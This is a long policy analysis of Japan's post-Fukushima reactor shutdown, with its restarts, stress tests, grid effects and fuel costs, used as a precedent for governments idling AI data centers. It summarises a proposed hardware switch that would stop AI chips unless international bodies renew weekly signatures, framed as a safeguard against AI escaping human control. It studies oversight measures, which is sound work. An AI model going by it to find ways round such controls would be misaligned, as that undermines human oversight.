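# Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima as a precedent for idling AI data centers

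## Japan's reactors before 2011 and the proposal to idle AI data centers

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's northeast coast caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, where three reactors melted down. All 54 of Japan's power reactors stopped, some that day and the rest over the following months, and most stayed off for years. Fifteen have since restarted. Owners have permanently closed 21, and the remaining 18 are idle, meaning they produce no power but could in principle return to service.

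Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control want governments to be able to idle the data centers that train and run AI models. No country has tried this. Japan's long nuclear shutdown may offer evidence of how such a stop might go, including how long it might last and who might pay for it.

### The industry on the eve of the accident

Japan has little fuel of its own and imports about 90% of its energy. *Nuclear Power in Japan*, by the World Nuclear Association, attributes the growth of the country's nuclear program largely to this dependence. The first commercial reactor, a small gas-cooled unit bought from Britain, began operating in July 1966. Only five reactors were running when the 1973 oil shock began, and oil still fuelled 66% of Japan's electricity in 1974. A major construction program followed. By early 2011, nuclear plants with a combined capacity of 47.5 gigawatts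 (GW) supplied almost 30% of Japan's electricity. A large reactor has a capacity of a little over 1 GW. The government planned to raise the nuclear share to 41% by 2017 and 50% by 2030.

By 2011, Japan's whole fleet used ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel, in one of two designs. In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and that water heats a second circuit, where steam forms and drives the turbine. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Fukushima Daiichi had boiling water reactors, and reactors of that design have been much slower to restart. The first restarted in October 2024, nine years after the first pressurized water reactor, and only three of the 15 restarted reactors are boiling water reactors.

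Regional utilities owned most of the reactors. Until the government opened the market in April 2016, each utility had a regulated monopoly on selling electricity to households in its area. The largest utility, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owned both Fukushima Daiichi and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which is on the opposite coast. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's seven reactors had a combined capacity of about 8.2 GW, making it the largest nuclear plant in the world, according to Power Magazine's *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance* (2026).

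Japan's regions could share little electricity in an emergency. The northeastern half of the main island, including Tokyo, runs on alternating current at 50 hertz, and the southwestern half, including Osaka and Nagoya, runs at 60, because the northeast first bought German equipment and the southwest bought American. Converters between the halves could carry only about 1.2 GW, roughly the output of one large reactor.

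The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw nuclear safety. The government had set it up in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. After the accident, two utilities, Chubu Electric and Shikoku Electric, admitted that they had recruited people, at NISA's instruction, to ask favorable questions at public symposiums on nuclear energy. An independent commission set up by parliament held 900 hours of hearings. Nuclear Engineering International reported in *a manmade accident* that the commission found the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to police.

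This history probably helps explain why the shutdown extended so far beyond the damaged plant. Every reactor in Japan had passed the same discredited agency's checks, so an existing license did little to reassure the public. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a new body under the environment ministry, took over in September 2012.

### From March 2011 to late 2026

According to METI's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, all plants suspended operation so that safety measures could be taken. They were under no general order to do so. The table gives the main dates and a running total of the reactors that have restarted under the July 2013 safety rules.

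| Date | Event | Restarted so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Earthquake, tsunami and meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi | 0 |
| September 2012 | The NRA replaces NISA | 0 |
| July 2013 | The NRA's new safety rules take effect | 0 |
| August and October 2015 | Sendai 1 and 2 start up | 2 |
| 2016 to 2018 | Takahama 3 and 4, Ikata 3, Ohi 3 and 4, Genkai 3 and 4 return | 9 |
| 2021 | Mihama 3 returns | 10 |
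| 2023 | Takahama 1 and 2 return | 12 |
| Late 2024 | Onagawa 2 and Shimane 2 start up | 14 |
| January to April 2026 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 starts up and enters commercial operation | 15 |
| September 2026 | Chubu Electric withdraws its application for Hamaoka 3 and 4 | 15 |
| October 2026 | The owner of Tokai 2 delays the end of its safety work to February 2029 | 15 |
| November 2026 | TEPCO puts its schedule for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 under revision | 15 |

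Ohi 3 and 4 also ran for a while from 2012 under provisional safety measures, before the new rules existed. Counts of restarts usually leave this out.

Sources can differ by months on when a reactor restarted, because they count different events as the restart. For example, TEPCO started Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in January 2026 but shut it down within hours, after an alarm went off during the withdrawal of control rods, which limit the nuclear reaction. TEPCO began a second attempt on 9 February. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, the unit returned to the grid on 16 February and began commercial operation on 16 April.

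No other reactor has followed it. The news site Nippon.com, in *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), still counted 15 restarts in October, and most of the news since the spring has been bad for the industry. In September, Chubu Electric's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant. It had emerged in January that the company had falsified data on the plant's earthquake resistance.

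Faulty concrete has delayed two other plants. At Tokai 2, northeast of Tokyo, builders left voids in the foundations of a sea wall. The owner changed the design and, on 30 October, postponed the end of the safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026).

On 26 November, TEPCO disclosed uneven concrete in the anti-terrorism facilities it is building for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7. Unit 7 is not allowed to run until its facility is finished. The August 2029 completion target no longer holds, and TEPCO has given no new date, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026). Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) puts the delay at more than a year.

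Unit 7 also shows how odd an idle reactor's legal position can be. Japanese reactors must shut down for a periodic inspection, normally routine, after about every 13 months of operation. Unit 7 began one on 23 August 2011, and 日本時事新聞 found it still under inspection in the prefecture's records for October 2026, more than 15 years later.

The World Nuclear Association's *Japan*, an outlook with capacity figures for October 2026, lists ten of the 18 idle reactors as having applied to restart, but that number appears to include the two at Hamaoka, without which it is eight. The NRA concluded in July 2024 that one of the eight, Tsuruga 2, does not meet the standards because of an active fault beneath it, so its prospects are poor. The next restart will probably be at Tomari, on the northern island of Hokkaido, in 2027.

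Some published figures make the recovery look much larger than it is. *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026), from EIA, the US government's energy statistics office, gives the 15 restarted reactors a combined capacity of 33 GW, and Power Magazine repeats the number. That can't be right, because it would mean an average of 2.2 GW per reactor, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a big one, has only 1.36 GW. JAIF gives 14.6 GW for the 15 restarted units and 33.1 GW for all 33 operable ones, so EIA's figure seems to be for the whole fleet. By JAIF's figure, Japan has recovered a little under a third of the nuclear capacity it had before the accident. Nuclear power's share of electricity has recovered about as far, to 9% in 2024.

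The government wants nuclear power to supply about 20% of Japan's electricity by fiscal year 2040, partly to power new data centers for generative AI.

### Proposals to stop AI computing

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings filled with accelerators, which are chips designed for the calculations AI models require. "Compute" usually means the amount of such calculation available. Limiting compute appeals to people who want to slow or stop AI development because the largest models need a great deal of it, and because industrial accelerators are easier to find and count than software or ideas.

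In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the proposal that most resembles the Japanese shutdown. His first choice for regulating AI is liability, which would make users, deployers or developers pay for the harm it causes. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the capability to cut available compute worldwide by 90 to 99% for one to two years. The cut would come at a critical moment, for instance after signs that a near-superintelligent system was starting to do things that risked catastrophe, to give the world time to prepare.

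Buterin describes several ways to build this capability, among them a registry of hardware and checks on its location. The more advanced version puts the brake into the hardware:

1. Manufacturers would fit each industrial AI chip with a trusted component that lets it run only while it holds a valid authorization.
2. The authorization would last a week. Renewing it would take signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
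3. All three would have to sign. If any one refused, the chips would stop within the week.
4. The signatures would not refer to particular devices, so nobody could authorize one data center without authorizing every other.

The fourth feature addresses Buterin's worry that a shutdown based only on law would soon include many exemptions for militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI disaster. The scheme excludes consumer hardware, which is one reason the target is 90 to 99% rather than 100%. Buterin also argues that the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it.

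This design has two consequences that matter for the comparison with Japan, though Buterin does not spell them out. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could prolong a pause by withholding its signature. The signatures also cover every device at once, so the whole industry would restart together, whereas Japan's reactors have restarted one at a time, each after its own review.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a 2026 bill in the US Congress, would stop the construction of new data centers but leave existing ones running. Japan has a small counterpart to this in the three reactors that were under construction in March 2011. Work on Shimane 3 and Ohma halted that year and resumed in 2012, while TEPCO's Higashidori 1 remains suspended. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also a 2026 bill in Congress, would pause advanced AI development, so it targets a kind of work rather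 than the machines themselves.

Japan's experience is most relevant to a narrower kind of AI pause, in which governments impose a temporary stop or deep cut on the use of existing industrial AI computing. Buterin's plan fits this description.

### Why Japan is a candidate precedent

Buterin's nuclear example is non-proliferation, which he cites as a case where holding a technology back has worked so far. He does not compare an AI pause to Japan's reactor shutdown, but the two would share several features. The shutdown hit a large industry that a modern economy depended on. Most of the cost of a reactor, like that of a data center, is paid up front, so an owner who has to switch one off saves only a small part of the cost and loses all of the income. For scale, World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* cites an estimate that running units 6 and 7 would add ¥100 billion,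 about $630 million, a year to TEPCO's earnings.

The reasons for stopping are also similar. Most of Japan's 54 reactors had not had an accident, but they stayed off because a disaster at one site had destroyed confidence in the standards that applied to all of them. An AI pause would idle thousands of machines that had caused no harm because a few others had caused harm or seemed about to.

For most of the shutdown, Japan also meant to use its reactors again. The government of 2011 wanted to greatly reduce the role of nuclear power, but it lost office in the 2012 elections, and in 2014 its successor declared nuclear a key source of round-the-clock power. Voters and ministers could therefore change the intention to restart while the plants stood idle, and an AI pause would face the same uncertainty.

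Japan shut down its reactors alone and could buy fossil fuel from abroad to replace the missing electricity, whereas in a worldwide cut in compute, no country could buy replacement compute from another. Japan also acted after a disaster that everyone had seen, while Buterin's proposed cut would ideally come before one.

The two stops differ most in length. Buterin asks for one to two years, and he regards the hardware switch as a stopgap in any case because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. Japan set no end date. Two years after the accident, when even the longer of Buterin's pauses would have ended, the NRA's new safety rules were still four months away. The first reactor restarted under them in August 2015, almost four and a half years after the accident, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was off for 13 years and 10 months.

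## How the reactors stopped without a general order

About two thirds of Japan's 54 reactors were running when the earthquake struck, and fourteen months later none were. The government never ordered the industry to shut down, and METI spent most of those months trying to restart reactors.

### The reactors the earthquake stopped

Counts of the reactors running on 11 March 2011 differ by one. Ichimura's 2017 doctoral thesis, *原発利用のための制度の変化に関する考察*, gives 36, of which ten shut down automatically. The US regulator, the NRC, counts 11 automatic shutdowns, which would make 37 running. The difference is Onagawa 2, on the northeast coast. An industry list in World Nuclear News' *Massive earthquake hits Japan* includes all three Onagawa reactors among the automatic shutdowns. Ichimura leaves out unit 2, probably because it was starting up that afternoon and was not yet producing power.

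Twenty-six reactors kept running after the March 2011 earthquake. Ohi 1, which had begun to start up the day before, soon became the 27th. The others were already off, mostly for periodic inspections, though DW reported that three at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had been idle since an earthquake in 2007. An inspection usually took about two months, so most owners expected to restart their reactors soon.

### The request to stop Hamaoka

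Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's plant on the Pacific coast, was the only one the government asked to shut down. It stands near the middle of the zone where seismologists expected the next great Tokai earthquake. On 27 April 2011, officials told ministers at a disaster-planning council that the chance of that earthquake within 30 years was 87%. The next day Banri Kaieda, the METI minister, privately told his most senior official that he wanted to stop the plant.

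METI then looked for a legal power to do it. By Ichimura's account, officials considered two:

- The law on reactors let the government order emergency measures when an earthquake or other disaster created a danger of a nuclear accident. Officials would have had to treat a 30-year probability as an emergency, at Hamaoka alone, although the probability had not suddenly risen.
- The electricity law let the minister suspend the use of equipment that did not meet technical standards. But Hamaoka had passed the usual inspections and taken the same emergency measures as other plants. If it fell short, so did every reactor in the country.

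They decided that neither would work and fell back on administrative guidance, the Japanese term for an official request with no binding force.

Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced on 6 May that he had asked Chubu to shut down Hamaoka's reactors until it had built a sea wall and other defenses. When a reporter asked about the legal basis, Kan replied, "I have simply made a request," according to the Prime Minister's Office transcript. He said he would keep trying to persuade Chubu if it refused.

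Chubu did not agree that the plant was in danger. World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* reported that the company expected a tsunami of at most 6 meters, while the site was 6 to 8 meters above the sea, behind dunes of 10 to 15 meters. Chubu also seems to have examined whether shareholders could hold it responsible for losses if it accepted a request with no legal basis, according to a Kyodo report in Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant*.

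Chubu Electric accepted Prime Minister Kan's request to shut down its Hamaoka plant on 9 May. According to Aichi Prefecture's timeline, the whole plant was off by 14 May, eight days after Kan made the request. Only units 4 and 5 had to stop, since unit 3 was already under inspection. The request had no legal force, but refusing was probably unattractive because Chubu needed METI's approval for its household prices and, sooner or later, for restarting its reactors.

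METI hoped that stopping Hamaoka would help the other plants. Officials described to Ichimura a strategy of treating Hamaoka as a special case because of the expected earthquake, and all other plants as safe to run. Kaieda said he had treated the two questions separately. One cabinet minister feared that other plants would instead stop "in a domino effect", according to Japan Disasters Archive's *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman, said on 9 May that the request did not reflect a change in nuclear policy, according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2011).

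### New conditions for restarting

Every reactor still had to stop for its periodic inspection, and the government now began to add conditions for its return.

METI issued the first instructions on 30 March 2011, telling utilities to prepare for a tsunami that knocked out a plant's power and cooling. Utilities had to bring in generator trucks and pumps within weeks and plan sea walls for later. They already had 56 trucks in place that day, and NISA counted only 62 in May. Ichimura's interviews suggest that NISA staff meant these measures for reactors that were already running and thought restarts would require more. METI's leaders still presented the measures as grounds for restarts.

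Genkai, on the southern island of Kyushu, was to restart first. Kaieda visited the prefecture in late June to seek its approval. The mayor of the host town had agreed, and the governor was due to decide in mid-July. Then the government announced that reactors would face "stress tests" modeled on Europe's. The governor said the plan "completely blew up", according to the Kyodo report *Japan to conduct nuclear plant 'stress tests' amid safety concerns*, published by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. On 8 July, Shikoku Electric postponed the restart of Ikata 3 as well. The day before, a NISA official had told the local assembly that he did not think a stress test was necessary to confirm a plant's safety, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear reactor stress tests* (2011).

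On 11 July, three ministers set out the new policy in *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan* (Edano, Kaieda and Hosono, 2011). They declared that the running reactors complied with the law and that the idle ones were also safe under it, but they wanted further tests because many people still doubted NISA's assurances. A primary assessment would determine whether a reactor under inspection could restart, and a secondary assessment of all plants would determine whether running reactors could continue.

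As a result, a reactor that happened to be running could keep going until its next inspection, while an identical one that had already stopped had to pass a test before restarting. In the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2011), Edano confirmed that the primary assessment would also apply to reactors that stopped later. He would not give a deadline, because the Nuclear Safety Commission, an expert body that was to check NISA's work, was independent.

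Ten days later, reporters asked Edano whether the tests were a condition for restarting, since the commission's chairman, Haruki Madarame, had said they were not. Edano called the word "condition" "tricky". He said nothing had changed legally. The METI minister still decided, after NISA had confirmed that the reactor was safe, and local approval was not a legal requirement either. Edano said the cabinet was adding a procedure to reassure people (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary (Excerpt)*, 2011).

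### What the stress tests computed

The utilities ran the tests themselves, as computer simulations. *Stress tests on reactors to look at four disaster scenarios* (Kobori, 2011) lists what they had to model: a major earthquake, a tsunami, the loss of all power at the plant, and the loss of all means of removing heat from the reactor. For each scenario, the utility calculated how far conditions could exceed those the plant was designed for before important equipment failed.

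The tests therefore produced a safety margin, but they set no minimum for passing. TEPCO, for example, reported that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1 and 7 had "some margin" against earthquakes and tsunamis larger than the design assumed. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), which opposes nuclear power, objected that the tests could reveal a plant's weak points but could not establish that it was safe. Madarame reportedly agreed that the results were no basis for judging safety, even though his own commission had to approve them.

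The governor of Fukui, which had 13 commercial reactors, would not accept the results as grounds for a restart and asked for provisional safety standards instead. The governor of Ehime, which hosts the Ikata plant, thought nuclear power was necessary but wanted four cabinet ministers to sign a document taking responsibility. "We cannot trust verbal assurances," he told Reuters in an interview carried by Insurance Journal in February 2012.

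### The count falls to zero

No reactor that stopped for a periodic inspection was back in operation by May 2012. The totals in the table come from Ichimura, The Washington Times (2011), Reuters (2011), World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactors await restart approvals*, Insurance Journal and Enerdata's *Japan shuts down last working nuclear reactor* (2012).

| Date | Reactors running | Source |
|---|---|---|
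| 11 March 2011, before the earthquake | 36 or 37 | Ichimura; NRC |
| Soon after the earthquake | 27 | Ichimura |
| End of April 2011 | 25 | Ichimura |
| Mid-July 2011 | 19 | The Washington Times |
| Later in 2011 | 13 | Reuters |
| 13 January 2012 | 5 | World Nuclear News |
| February 2012 | 3 | Insurance Journal |
| 5 May 2012 | 0 | Enerdata |

According to the January figures, 32 of the idle reactors had shut down for inspections and not restarted. Another 17 were off because of the tsunami or at the government's request, which matches the 14 reactors at the four plants where the earthquake had tripped reactors, plus Hamaoka's three. Ordinary inspections therefore accounted for almost twice as many idle reactors as the disaster and the prime minister's request combined.

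Tomari 3 was the last reactor to stop. Its inspection should have taken a little over two months, but it has still not restarted. Its shutdown left Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years. The Asahi Shimbun wrote in *Official wavering made nuclear-free dreams a reality* that "there has been no concerted policy" behind this. Kan had called for a future without nuclear power, but he had left office, and his successor, Yoshihiko Noda, wanted reactors restarted before the summer.

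### The exception at Ohi

Noda's best chance of a restart was Ohi 3 and 4, in Fukui. Their owner, Kansai Electric, supplied Osaka and the surrounding region and had depended heavily on nuclear power. Ohi 3 had stopped for inspection in March 2011 and Ohi 4 in July. Kansai submitted their stress test results that autumn, NISA finished its review in February 2012, and the Nuclear Safety Commission confirmed it in March.

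Noda and three other ministers began work on 3 April on the standards that Fukui's governor had demanded. Ten days later they had finished the standards and decided that Ohi met them. On 1 May, METI told neighboring Shiga Prefecture that the ministers had rearranged the past year's measures to make them easier for people to understand, without creating anything technically new.

Local opinion was split. Quintana's *What Price Nuclear Zero for Japan?* (2012) cites a survey in which 54% of residents in the host town supported the restart, compared with 32% in neighboring towns. Nationally, 59% opposed restarts and 16% favored them. The prefectures of Kyoto and Shiga wanted stronger guarantees. The city and prefecture of Osaka, which would receive much of the power, set eight conditions, including new tests under completely rewritten standards.

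Kansai argued for the restart by forecasting that, without nuclear power, it would fall 16.3% short of peak demand that summer. An independent committee revised the shortfall to 15%. The mayor of Ohi and the governor of Fukui eventually agreed to the restart, and Noda announced it on 16 June, saying he was protecting people's livelihoods. According to the World Nuclear Association, Edano, by then METI minister, conceded that disaster prevention could never earn "a perfect score".

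Crowds protested outside the prime minister's office on Friday evenings that summer, and demonstrators blocked the entrance to the Ohi plant as the restart began. CNIC argued that the government should at least have waited for the parliamentary commission's report on the accident and for the new regulator. Ohi 3 started up at the beginning of July, ending the first period without nuclear power after about two months, and unit 4 followed later that month.

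The World Nuclear Association expected that more approvals could soon follow, but none did. By May, utilities had filed stress tests for 19 reactors. Quintana reports that three had cleared both reviews, but the Asahi Shimbun found that the third, Ikata 3, was still waiting for the commission. In September 2012, the NRA replaced NISA and stopped using the tests to decide on restarts. JAIF explains that the NRA would write new safety rules and judge reactors by those instead. The rules took effect ten months later, and until then there was no test an idle reactor could pass to restart.

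Ohi 3 and 4 ran for a little over a year and shut down in September 2013 for their next periodic inspection. Japan was again without nuclear power, this time for almost two years, until Sendai 1 restarted in August 2015. A government that favored nuclear power was in office throughout this second period.

### Why inaction was enough

After Fukushima, the Japanese government requested the shutdown of one plant, Hamaoka. Reactors at the other plants shut down under the usual inspection rule, and nobody then made the decisions needed to restart them. People often mistakenly say that the government ordered Japan's reactors to shut down. Even the trade press called the Hamaoka request an order at the time, as in Industrial Info Resources' *Chubu Electric Begins Shutdown of Hamaoka Nuclear Power Station* (2011).

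A utility that could not restart a reactor without passing a test, and could not find out when the test would end, was not much freer than one under orders to stay shut. Japanese law now partly recognizes this. Since June 2025, owners may seek permission to run reactors beyond 60 years to make up for certain time lost since the accident. According to METI (2025), this includes time lost to new safety rules and time spent following administrative guidance, whether officials had asked the owner to stop or placed conditions on running. Time shut down under a formal order counts only if the order is later overturned or found invalid.

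The lack of a general order affected how the shutdown could end. A government can lift an order, or a court can strike it down, but Japan's idle reactors had no such order to remove. To restart one in 2012, the utility, NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission, four ministers, a mayor and a governor all had to act or agree. Any of them could prolong the shutdown by waiting, and nobody had to take responsibility for continuing it, while anyone who approved a restart might be blamed for a later accident.

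The inspection rule also determined how quickly the reactors stopped. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear stress tests begin for Japan* pointed out in 2011 that every reactor would be off by the middle of 2012 if nobody authorized any restarts, and that is what happened. Apart from Hamaoka, the order in which reactors stopped depended more on their inspection dates than on how dangerous they were. Tomari 3, the last to stop, was also the newest reactor in the country.

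Buterin's weekly authorizations for AI chips would also make stopping the default, but the chips would all stop at once. Japan's reactors were due for inspection on different dates, which gave the electricity system time to adjust.

### What the slow decline gave the grid

Tokyo had already experienced a sudden loss of generating capacity when the earthquake stopped 13 of TEPCO's thermal power stations as well as its reactors in Fukushima. For 15 March, the company expected demand of 37 GW and had 33 GW available, according to World Nuclear News' *Rolling blackouts as Japanese efforts continue*. TEPCO divided its region into five groups and planned to cut power to each in turn for about three hours.

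Kan announced the power cuts on the evening of 13 March, and the first was due at 6:20 the next morning. Ministers then realized that the cuts would endanger patients who depended on ventilators at home. Officials needed until 10 a.m. to contact them all. At about 1 a.m., Edano summoned a TEPCO vice president and threatened to have the company prosecuted if anyone died. TEPCO persuaded large customers to use less power, and the first cuts came after 4 p.m.

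Chubu had eight days to shut down the Hamaoka plant, in the mild weather of May, and the plant supplied only about 12% of the company's electricity. Within two weeks of the shutdown request, Japan's carmakers had agreed to close their factories on Thursdays and Fridays from July to September and work at weekends, when electricity demand was lower.

The remaining reactors stopped for inspections at an average rate of about two a month, on dates the utilities knew in advance. By July 2011, the utilities had drawn up summer plans that assumed no restarts. Shikoku Electric, whose reactors had supplied 40% of its region's demand, brought a mothballed oil-fired plant back into service, bought power from companies with their own generators and postponed maintenance elsewhere. A government rule of March 2011 made such delays easier by letting thermal plants put off their legally required inspections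 by up to a year at a time, and normally by no more than two years in total, according to METI.

By the spring of 2012, the utilities expected national supply to fall only 0.4% short of peak summer demand with no reactors running, if customers saved power. TEPCO, which had imposed blackouts a year earlier, forecast a surplus of 4.5%. JAIF, however, forecast a national shortage of 12%. Although the reactors had stopped gradually, Kansai still expected a shortage, which is why Ohi restarted.

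An overnight stop would have been far harder to absorb. The 26 reactors that ran through the earthquake had a combined capacity of about 25 GW, and a shortage of 4 GW had already caused blackouts in Tokyo.

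## Replacing nuclear electricity and counting the fuel bill

Japan replaced most of its lost nuclear electricity by burning more fuel in power plants it already had. Fossil fuels generated 62% of its electricity in fiscal year (FY) 2010, which ended in March 2011. By FY2012 they generated 88%, according to the minutes of a METI committee that checked twice a year whether Japan would have enough power. That was higher than the 80% share in 1973, the year of the first oil shock. The fossil share was still 88% in 2014, according to Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

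### Old plants and imported fuel

Utilities had normally built enough plants to meet the year's highest demand with 8 to 10% to spare. Demand is much lower for most of the year, so the utilities could now run many gas- and oil-fired plants during hours when they would otherwise have been idle.

The committee argued in April 2014 over whether this was foresight. One member, Matsumura, thought a company that relied on reactors should keep a lot of spare capacity, because a single accident or scandal could stop many of them at once. Kyushu Electric's representative answered that before Fukushima the company had never thought of nuclear power as unreliable and had kept only the usual reserve. Since then, it had managed with help from other utilities.

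The spare plants were expensive to run. In FY2013, fuel for a kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity cost about ¥4 at a coal plant, ¥13 at a gas plant and ¥18 at an oil plant, compared with ¥1 at a reactor. Coal plants could add little, probably because they were so cheap to run that they were already running most of the time. According to a memo to another METI committee by Hitoshi Yoshioka, a critic of nuclear power, the utilities' consumption of crude and heavy fuel oil rose from 11 million to almost 30 million kiloliters between 2010 and 2012. Their use of liquefied natural gas (LNG) rose from 42 million to 56 million tonnes over the same period.

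Plants more than 40 years old made up 35% of oil-fired capacity in FY2013, up from 6% in FY2010. Unplanned stoppages at old fossil-fuel plants rose about 1.7-fold over the same period. Some units that utilities had brought out of mothballs after the earthquake were in such poor condition by 2014 that their owners mothballed them again.

Supply therefore stayed tight for several years. For the winter of 2013–14, Hokkaido Electric expected to have 0.41 GW to spare, but breakdowns had once cut its supply by 1.37 GW, and its link to the main island could carry only 0.6 GW, according to METI. The summer of 2014 was the first with no reactors running. METI's committee forecast that, without power sent from eastern Japan through the frequency converters, central and western Japan would have a reserve of 2.7%, below its 3% minimum. For August 2016, with only the two Sendai reactors running, METI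 forecast a national reserve of 9.1%.

Japan bought most of its LNG under long-term contracts, many of them tied to the price of crude oil, and the rest as single cargoes on the spot market. High oil prices therefore made gas expensive just as Japan needed more of it. The average import price in Yoshioka's figures rose from about ¥50,000 a tonne in 2010 to ¥72,000 in 2012, so the utilities' LNG bill nearly doubled although they burned only a third more. In 2014, METI hoped that newly approved US export projects would provide cheaper gas. American LNG made up only 7% of Japan's imports in 2025, compared with 39% from Australia, according to the EIA.

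### Lower demand and solar power

Fossil fuels replaced only part of the lost nuclear output. Wakeyama (2015), in *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?*, compared the utilities' output before and after the accident. Reactors generated 288 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) in FY2010 and none in FY2014, while fossil-fuel plants increased their output by 164 TWh, or 57% of the loss.

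Lower demand and renewable energy accounted for much of the rest. So did customers leaving the old utilities for new suppliers, as Wakeyama acknowledges in a footnote. These statistics exclude the new suppliers' plants, some of which presumably burned fossil fuel too, so 57% is probably a little low.

Solar power grew quickly, but much of the growth came years after the shutdown. From July 2012, a feed-in tariff required utilities to buy renewable electricity at a generous fixed price. Renewables, including hydropower, still supplied only 10.9% of electricity in FY2013, according to METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy. Their share reached 21.8% in FY2022 and, according to the Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (2026), 23.0% in FY2024. In 2023, solar panels generated 96.5 TWh, more than the 84.1 TWh from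 reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association.

Winter demand peaked after dark, so METI's winter forecasts counted no solar power. Solar was also expensive at first. *Economic and Energy Outlook of Japan through FY2017* (Aoshima, Tomokawa et al., 2016) estimated that the feed-in tariff could cost customers ¥56 trillion over 20 years if every project approved by March 2016 went ahead. That would average ¥2.8 trillion a year, about as much as the replacement fuel cost annually.

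### The trade balance and emissions

The table shows the utilities' fuel bill and emissions as the reactors stopped. The replacement fuel cost is METI's estimate of how much of the bill was due to the shutdown. All figures come from the 2016 METI paper and cover the nine mainland utilities, though the emissions figures may also include Okinawa's small utility.

| Fiscal year | Reactor output as a share of the maximum | Total fuel bill (¥ trillion) | Replacement fuel cost (¥ trillion) | Utilities' CO2 (million tonnes) |
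|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 67.3% | 3.6 | – | 374 |
| 2011 | 23.7% | 5.9 | 2.3 | 439 |
| 2012 | 3.9% | 7.0 | 3.1 | 486 |
| 2013 | 2.3% | 7.7 | 3.6 | 484 |
| 2014 | 0% | 7.2 | 3.4 | 457 |

In 2011, Japan had its first annual trade deficit in 31 years, and by 2013 the deficit had grown to ¥11.5 trillion, then a record. The government's 2014 energy plan, which Yoshioka quotes, blamed this partly on fuel imports. Masakazu Toyoda, the head of the Institute of Energy Economics, Japan (IEEJ), spoke of a "drain of national wealth", according to World Nuclear News' *Economic cost of Japan's nuclear shutdown*. But METI's estimate of the replacement fuel cost is less than a third of the 2013 deficit, so Japan would have had a large deficit that year even if every reactor had been running.

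The effect on emissions is clearer. The utilities emitted 30% more CO2 in FY2012 than in FY2010, an increase of 112 million tonnes. Japan's total CO2 emissions from energy rose by only 82 million tonnes because other sectors cut theirs. The total peaked in FY2013 at 1,235 million tonnes.

### How METI calculated the cost

METI did not work out the replacement fuel cost from fuel receipts. It estimated what it would have cost to generate all the missing nuclear electricity from fossil fuels:

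1. It took the reactors' average output in FY2008 to FY2010, 274.8 TWh a year, and subtracted whatever the restarted reactors produced.
2. It assumed that fossil-fuel plants generated all of the remainder. It divided this among LNG, oil and coal according to how each utility's use of its plants had changed since FY2010.
3. It multiplied each amount by the cost of the fuel per kWh, which it derived from import prices and the efficiency of the plants. A gas plant, for example, burned about 146 grams of LNG per kWh.
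4. It subtracted the nuclear fuel that the idle reactors had saved, at ¥1 per kWh.

For FY2014, METI estimated that replacing nuclear electricity took 191.9 TWh from LNG at ¥13 per kWh, 67.6 TWh from oil at ¥16 and 15.3 TWh from coal at ¥4. The fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion. Subtracting almost ¥0.3 trillion for the nuclear fuel saved leaves a net extra cost of ¥3.4 trillion, after rounding.

The estimate then fell to ¥1.8 trillion for FY2015 and ¥1.3 trillion for FY2016, although few reactors had restarted. The fall came mostly from cheaper fuel, as the cost of LNG dropped from ¥13 to ¥8 per kWh in one year. METI's estimates for FY2011 to FY2016 total ¥15.5 trillion.

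This cost was foreseeable. In 2011, IEEJ forecast that replacing the output of all the reactors would add ¥3.47 trillion to the FY2012 fuel bill, according to Energia.gr's *Japan Power Bills Could Rise 18% Without Nuclear Power*. METI later put that year's cost at ¥3.1 trillion, though two reactors ran for most of the year.

### The dispute over ¥3.6 trillion

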